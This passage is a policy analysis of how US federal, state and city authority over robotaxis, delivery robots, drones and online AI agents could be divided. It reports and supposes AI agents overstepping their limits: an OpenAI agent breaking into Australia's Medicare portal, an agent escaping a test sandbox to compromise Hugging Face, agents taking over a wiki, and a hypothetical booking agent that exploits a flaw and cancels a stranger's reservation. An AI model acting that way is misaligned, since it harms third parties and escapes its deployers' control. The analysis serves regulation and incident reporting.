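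Preemption has stopped a robotaxi bill before. The House unanimously passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate never voted on its own version. Opponents, led by Senator Dianne Feinstein of California, objected to its effect on state law and its weak consumer protection. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* notes that no company ran a commercial robotaxi service then, but robotaxis now carry passengers in several cities.

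That growth weakens the claim that companies cannot expand under different state rules, but it does not show that the differences are harmless, particularly for trucks that cross state lines. The industry's trade association asked Congress in February for a comprehensive national framework (Farrah, 2026, *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*). A month earlier, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had warned that some proposals would "eliminate state and local consumer laws" (Brooks, 2026, *Center for Auto Safety testimony for Energy and Commerce*). The February text of the SELF DRIVE Act partly addresses that concern by preserving general consumer protection laws.

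### Delivery robots on the sidewalk

NHTSA's standards apply to vehicles made mainly for public roads, so they do not cover a robot built for the sidewalk. States have set the basic limits instead. Virginia's 2017 law, the first of its kind, allowed delivery robots that weighed less than 50 pounds without cargo and traveled no faster than 10 miles per hour. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows robots that weigh up to 550 pounds without cargo and travel at up to 12 miles per hour on sidewalks and 25 on roads.

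States also differ on how much cities may restrict the robots. Virginia's original law let cities set stricter limits or keep robots out. Other states limit local bans, and a city in one of those states that prohibited robots could lose in court, as Michigan counties did over drones. The city might still be able to regulate where robots wait or how many use a block, depending on the wording of the state law.

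In 2017, San Francisco capped testing at nine robots across the whole city, with a maximum of three per company and a top speed of 3 miles per hour. These limits protected pedestrians but were close to a ban, since no company could build a delivery business with three robots.

Weight and speed limits can miss problems caused by groups of robots. On August 31, 2026, several Coco delivery robots crowded together on a Chicago sidewalk. Coco said a deployment error had made them reroute simultaneously as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) reported that residents were frustrated by blocked sidewalks. Each robot could have met a state's weight and speed limits while the group still forced a wheelchair user into the street.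 A city could address this more directly by requiring companies to keep a clear path and limiting how many robots may gather in one place.

### One grocery company, two machines

Suppose a grocery company delivers in one city by sidewalk robot and autonomous drone. The same AI model, licensed from a developer in another state, interprets camera images and steers both machines. State law allows robots on sidewalks, limits their weight and speed, and lets cities regulate but not ban them. The drone flies beyond visual line of sight under individual FAA approvals because Part 108 is not final.

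The table marks each entry as settled law, contested or only proposed. "Gap" means that no regulator has clear responsibility.

| Subject | Sidewalk robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety | Gap for everyday errors; federal AI regulator proposed | FAA reviews the flight operation (settled); federal AI regulator proposed |
| Machine design | State weight and speed limits (settled); gap for most other features | FAA (settled) |
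| Routes | State law, plus city rules that do not amount to a ban (settled) | FAA for safety and efficiency (settled); state limits at low altitude for other reasons (contested) |
| Stopping or landing places | City, within state law (settled) | City for individual sites (settled); citywide takeoff and landing bans (contested) |
| Privacy | State law (settled) | State laws against spying (settled); state no-fly limits for privacy (contested) |
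| Injury claims | State courts (settled); developer's share of liability (contested) | State courts (settled); developer's share and role of federal safety standards (contested) |
| Emergency shutdown | Gap unless state law or a city permit provides for it | FAA can suspend the operator's permission, and trained police can stop a threatening drone (settled) |

The city's and the FAA's authority would overlap during a street festival. The city could keep the robots off the crowded block and prohibit drone landings there, but it would have to ask the FAA to close the airspace above for safety. If the FAA had not acted before the festival began, the robots would stay away while the drones continued to fly over the crowd. They could avoid this by agreeing on a single form for planned events, which the city would use to describe the crowd and the FAA would use to decide on the airspace.

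City and FAA authority would also overlap at a customer's front steps. The city can regulate where a drone leaves its package, while the FAA regulates the drone's descent. If the city prohibited deliveries within 20 feet of a sidewalk to protect pedestrians, the delivery company could call this a flight-safety rule and argue that federal law preempts it. The city could defend the same distance much more easily if the rule applied to a parked robot.

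The most serious gap concerns the model that the robots and drones share. Suppose an update from the developer causes it to mistake people in dark raincoats for shadows. Later the same day, a robot knocks down a pedestrian and a drone lowers a bag of groceries onto a customer. The city investigates the first accident and the FAA investigates the second. Neither has to tell the other, and they may never learn that the machines use the same model. If the FAA grounded the drones, the robots would keep running with the same fault.

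Existing AI laws would not help much. California's frontier law concerns catastrophic risks, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the government suspend a model only if such a risk was imminent. The pedestrian could sue the grocery company and perhaps the developer, but a court might take years to identify the cause.

Better reporting could close much of this gap without changing who regulates either machine. The company would have to name the model version in every injury report and send the report to both the city and the FAA within a day. Each regulator could stop the machines it oversees without waiting for the other. A federal office would examine the model if reports about different machines suggested a common fault, and could order the developer to withdraw the update everywhere. The Transportation Department could reasonably house the office because it already contains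 the FAA and NHTSA, though Congress would probably have to give the department authority over sidewalk robots and the companies that supply their models.

The reporting rule could cover only injuries and a short list of near misses, such as a robot entering a crosswalk against the light, because a small company might object to reporting every minor bump to two governments. The model's developer should receive the reports too, because other companies may use the same model in machines that neither the city nor the FAA regulates.

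## How could oversight of agents that act online be divided?

Federal regulators could examine the models behind online agents, while states enforce the law on behalf of residents the agents harm. Both would first have to find out whose agent acted, which is harder online than in a park or on a sidewalk. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare data portal in Australia, and the government there did not learn of it until September. In the United States, a federal appeals court has ruled that Perplexity, an AI company, probably did not violate hacking laws when its shopping agent used Amazon's website, because its customers were the ones who gained access.

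### One purchase, several locations

An online agent's developer, deployer, user and server may be in four different states, and the person it harms may be in a fifth.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the store, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). A customer in Oregon could buy a lamp with help from a server in Virginia.

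The server's location is the weakest basis for a state's authority. A company can move its computing to another data center without customers noticing, so it could choose its regulator by choosing where to rent machines.

The user's location is more useful. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the validity of a state internet law should depend partly on whether online services can reliably tell which state a user is in. A travel site can often work this out from a billing address.

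But an agent can also harm people who have never used it. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cybersecurity agency, described an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user and removed another customer from a waiting list (ASD, 2026). The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. The company that supplied the assistant might know where its user lived, but it had little reason to know anything about the other gym customer.

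### Who learned of the Medicare breach, and when?

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent fails to get non-public data from a health institute, then breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
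| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email during a daily check |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of the breach |

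The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, and a deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened that. The company then waited at least four weeks to tell Services Australia. A 72-hour limit, like the one in New York's frontier law, would have removed most of that wait. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days of delay.

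The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for a new kind of incident like this one. The review recommended that Australia consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time.

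Australia's main cybersecurity statute, the Cyber Security Act 2024, offered little help. It requires certain businesses to report ransomware payments, but its provisions on sharing information about significant cyber incidents are voluntary (Australian Government, 2024). California's frontier law probably would not have covered the breach either, since nobody was physically hurt. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report to California rather than to the agency whose portal its agent had entered.

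Voluntary disclosure had already failed once. According to Nolan (2026), a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it.

During the Medicare incident, OpenAI could stop its agent and Services Australia could repair its portal, but Australia had no dedicated regulator to examine the model. The government plans to create one and to make AI breach reporting mandatory, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that it also plans "significant penalties". The laws would start in 2027.

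Penalties should work reasonably well against a company that wants to do business in Australia. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to members of parliament in person. A developer with no Australian customers or staff could more easily ignore a fine.

An American state would have a similar problem if an out-of-state company's agent broke into its unemployment database. The company would need to notify both the agency that runs the database, which could fix the flaw, and a central office, which could check whether the same agent had broken in elsewhere. Each would need a contact address that someone monitors around the clock.

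### How far can a state's AI law reach?

The Commerce Clause limits state laws even if Congress has passed no law on the subject, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. A court can strike down even a law that does not favor local businesses if its burden on interstate commerce is excessive compared with its local benefits.

The leading recent case is the US Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), on California's pork ban. The producers argued that the law was invalid because it would force farmers in other states to change how they raised pigs, but they did not claim that it favored California's farmers. The Court rejected their argument, although four of the nine justices would have let them try to prove that the burden was excessive.

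The decision narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause by refusing to automatically bar evenhanded state laws that affect people in other states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023). The American Innovators Network (2025), an industry group, accepts in a memo on state AI laws that practical effects in other states alone don't invalidate a law. New York's frontier law would therefore probably survive a challenge based only on such effects.

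A state still may not tie the price a company charges its residents to the price the company charges in other states. In a footnote, the Court also suggested that a law like an old Illinois statute, which applied to corporate takeovers with no connection to Illinois, might raise a separate question about the territorial limits of state power.

Suppose Georgia required travel agents that use AI to get a customer's approval before spending more than $500. Georgia could probably enforce this for customers in Georgia. It would have a much weaker case if it applied the rule to every company with any Georgia customers, even when a Texan was booking a hotel in Maine.

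Lawyers still disagree about how much *Ross* changed. *The Gadfly of the Dormant Commerce Clause* (Badger, 2025) describes the doctrine against states regulating beyond their borders as persisting after the decision. The venture capital firm a16z, which has a financial interest because it invests in AI companies, stresses that the dormant Commerce Clause still limits what states can do. Its argument is strongest for rules on training. Incompatible training rules would force a developer to build separate models, a heavier burden than the one in *Ross*, where a farmer could raise some pigs for California and others for Ohio. The state frontier laws do not yet create that conflict.

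Congress can also authorize state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. A federal AI statute could therefore specify which state may regulate which transactions, instead of leaving judges to decide case by case.

### Four ways to divide authority

The White House and the sponsors of the June 2026 draft bill wanted to divide authority between development and deployment, and the Carnegie study called this a natural place to start. That division suits a company that trains one model for the whole country, but an agent can harm outsiders before anyone deploys it. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. If a state responded with new rules on how developers contain agents during testing, OpenAI could object that the state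 was regulating development, and the state could answer that it was protecting local businesses from hacking.

Oversight could also be divided by type of harm. The July version of the FRONTIER Act did this in part, by reserving certain rules on catastrophic risk for the federal government. This division would let national security specialists deal with attacks on power grids while state consumer offices deal with unwanted charges. But an incident's seriousness may not be clear on the first day. The Medicare breach did little immediate damage, and PM&C's reviewers found that uncertainty about how new it was had kept officials from considering its wider implications early. An agent that can break into a statistics portal may also be able to break into a hospital. Companies should therefore report every unauthorized break-in to both levels of government until someone has assessed it.

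CSET's researchers favor a division by sector, in which existing regulators cover AI in their own fields. A banking regulator already knows how a bank should handle deposits, so it is likely to spot a bad practice sooner than a new AI agency would. A general-purpose assistant is harder to assign to one regulator, because it might move money out of a savings account, buy a plane ticket and forward a medical record in a single errand. Three regulators would then each see part of what happened. No specialist agency supervises waiting lists, so the customer displaced by the gym booking would have to rely on general consumer law.

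Dividing oversight by the injured person's location would let each state protect its residents, as Minnesota did when it banned nudification tools. The *Texas Law Review* essay defends a related approach based on the location of the user, who may not be the person harmed. A leak of data about people in all 50 states would be a hard case, because it could lead to 50 investigations of one mistake. States already accept much of that duplication, since each has its own law requiring companies to tell residents about certain data breaches.

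The injured person's location is the best basis for deciding which state handles compensation and consumer protection. People know which state they live in, and their attorney general has a reason to help them. Location is a poor basis for deciding who tests a model, because all 50 states would have a claim to test the same one. The federal government could do that testing without taking over the states' consumer cases.

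### Amazon v. Perplexity

Website owners also write rules for agents. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay out of the parts of its website that require a login, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon accused Perplexity of breaking both rules and said it could not tell the activity of Perplexity's Comet browser from a human customer's.

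Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a user has the same permissions as that user, according to Search Engine Journal. Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' accounts while the case continued.

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the hacking laws apply to a person who gains access to a computer. The judges considered Comet's assistant "a tool, not a person", so the person gaining access was the customer. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the laws could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using an agent. The Knight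 First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group that had filed a brief against Amazon's broad interpretation, welcomed a narrower interpretation.

The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, including through tort claims (civil lawsuits over wrongful harm). They also said Amazon could still regulate its own users through its terms of service.

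In the latest ruling, on September 10, the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that the company's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it may be able to reopen the question of who gained access.

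Amazon had just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, saying that it too did not identify itself while browsing. An Amazon spokesperson said that shopping agents should work openly and respect a store's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. That demand is reasonable when an agent might expose customers' passwords. But Amazon also told reporters that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages, so it has a commercial reason to keep them out. A regulator could require agents to identify themselves without letting every store exclude them.

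The ruling makes sense when a customer asks for a lamp and the assistant buys it. It is less helpful when an agent does something its user never requested, as in the gym booking. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, thought the decision would lead courts to look more closely at how much a software provider does to help its users. He expected this to produce inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits.

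### Identifiers, logs and shared reports

An identifier would let a website or a victim find out who is responsible for an agent. The simplest version would go in the line of text that a browser already sends to every website, which is the method Amazon's terms suggest. Anyone can change that text, so a more secure version would add a digital signature that the website could check against a public list of deployers.

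| Question | Drone with Remote ID | Agent with a signed identifier |
|---|---|---|
| What would it identify? | One aircraft, its location and its operator's position or takeoff point | The deployer, the model version and one particular task |
| Who could look it up? | Anyone nearby can read the signal, but the FAA holds the owner's name | Any website could see the deployer, but only the deployer would know the customer's name |
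| What could a hostile user do? | Fly a drone that does not broadcast | Omit the signature and pose as a person, or steal a deployer's signing key |

A person can see or hear a nearby drone even if it broadcasts nothing, but an unsigned agent may look like an ordinary shopper. Websites could respond by requiring a signature only for risky actions, such as making dozens of bookings a minute. Blocking all visitors without a signature would also exclude people who browse for themselves.

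Identifiers would work best for companies that follow the law but lose control of an agent. If OpenAI's agent had carried one in June, Services Australia could have contacted the company as soon as its staff noticed the intrusion. The deployer would have to add the identifier outside the agent's control, because an agent that finds a way around a login page might also remove an identifier it can edit.

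Investigators need to know what an agent did as well as who deployed it. ASD advises organizations to log agents' actions and outcomes, set up alerts for unusual behavior and make sure they can halt an agent. A useful log would include the user's instructions, the websites the agent visited and any approval the user gave. It would also contain private information, so the deployer should keep it and hand over only the relevant part after an incident. Logs do little to limit harm unless a person or an automated system checks them promptly. OpenAI evidently had records detailed enough to reconstruct the Medicare breach, but nobody examined the relevant ones for weeks.

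Shared incident reports could reveal a fault that affects several companies. The OECD, an international organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, the OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026), describes a malfunction that lasted about four hours and caused no reported harm beyond inconvenience. The monitor classified it from a news article. A monitor that relies on news articles can miss a break-in that only the developer knows about. Mandatory reports from developers and deployers would fill that gap, and a regulator could keep the technical details confidential until the victim had repaired its system.

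### One trip, losses in three states

Suppose a woman in Ohio asks a travel company's AI agent to book a particular inn in Vermont for a weekend. The company is in Texas and uses a model from a California developer on servers in Virginia. The inn is full. The agent finds a flaw in the inn's booking system, cancels a Georgia man's reservation and books his room for her. It also posts the woman's name, card number and security code in a public comment field, where a thief finds them.

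| Injured party | Loss | Likely claim under existing law | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio customer | $1,500 in fraudulent charges, until her bank refunds them | Breach of contract or state consumer law | The company's terms may limit her claims |
| Georgia guest | $600 for another hotel | Refund from the inn, or negligence by the travel company | He may have to sue outside Georgia |
| Vermont inn | $2,000 for repairs and a lost booking | Negligence by the travel company | Proving what the agent did |

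The Georgia man may have to sue elsewhere because the travel company never dealt with him or aimed anything at Georgia. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a Nevada court could not hear a case against a Georgia police officer just because the people whose money he had seized lived in Nevada. Georgia's attorney general could face the same objection, so if oversight were divided by where the injured person is, Georgia might have an interest in the case but no power over the company. Vermont would have a stronger claim to jurisdiction because the agent broke into a business there.

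The inn could also consider a hacking claim. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that the Ohio customer was the one who gained access, although she had only asked for a room. A Vermont court does not have to follow that decision and could distinguish the case because the agent broke in instead of using her account.

If federal regulators handled only catastrophic harm, nobody would examine the model, even though hundreds of other companies might use it. A division by sector would also leave a gap, because the federal Transportation Department can act against unfair practices by companies that sell plane tickets, but this trip involved only a hotel. The most useful split here is between development and deployment, as long as federal and state officials can see the same log. Federal officials would ask why the model exploited the flaw, and state officials would ask why the travel company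 let it cancel a stranger's booking without approval.

Under a workable system, the inn would find the agent's identifier in its records and contact the travel company, which would stop the agent immediately. Within 72 hours, the company would notify the customer, the inn and the developer, and send one report to a federal office. The inn would tell the Georgia man, since it has his phone number. The federal office would forward the report to the attorneys general of Ohio, Georgia and Vermont, and ask the developer whether other customers' agents had done the same thing.

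The three attorneys general could investigate together, with Vermont in the lead, and each could still apply their own state's law. The losses total only $4,100, so none would be likely to open a case over this booking alone. They would have much more reason to act if the federal office had received 400 similar reports.
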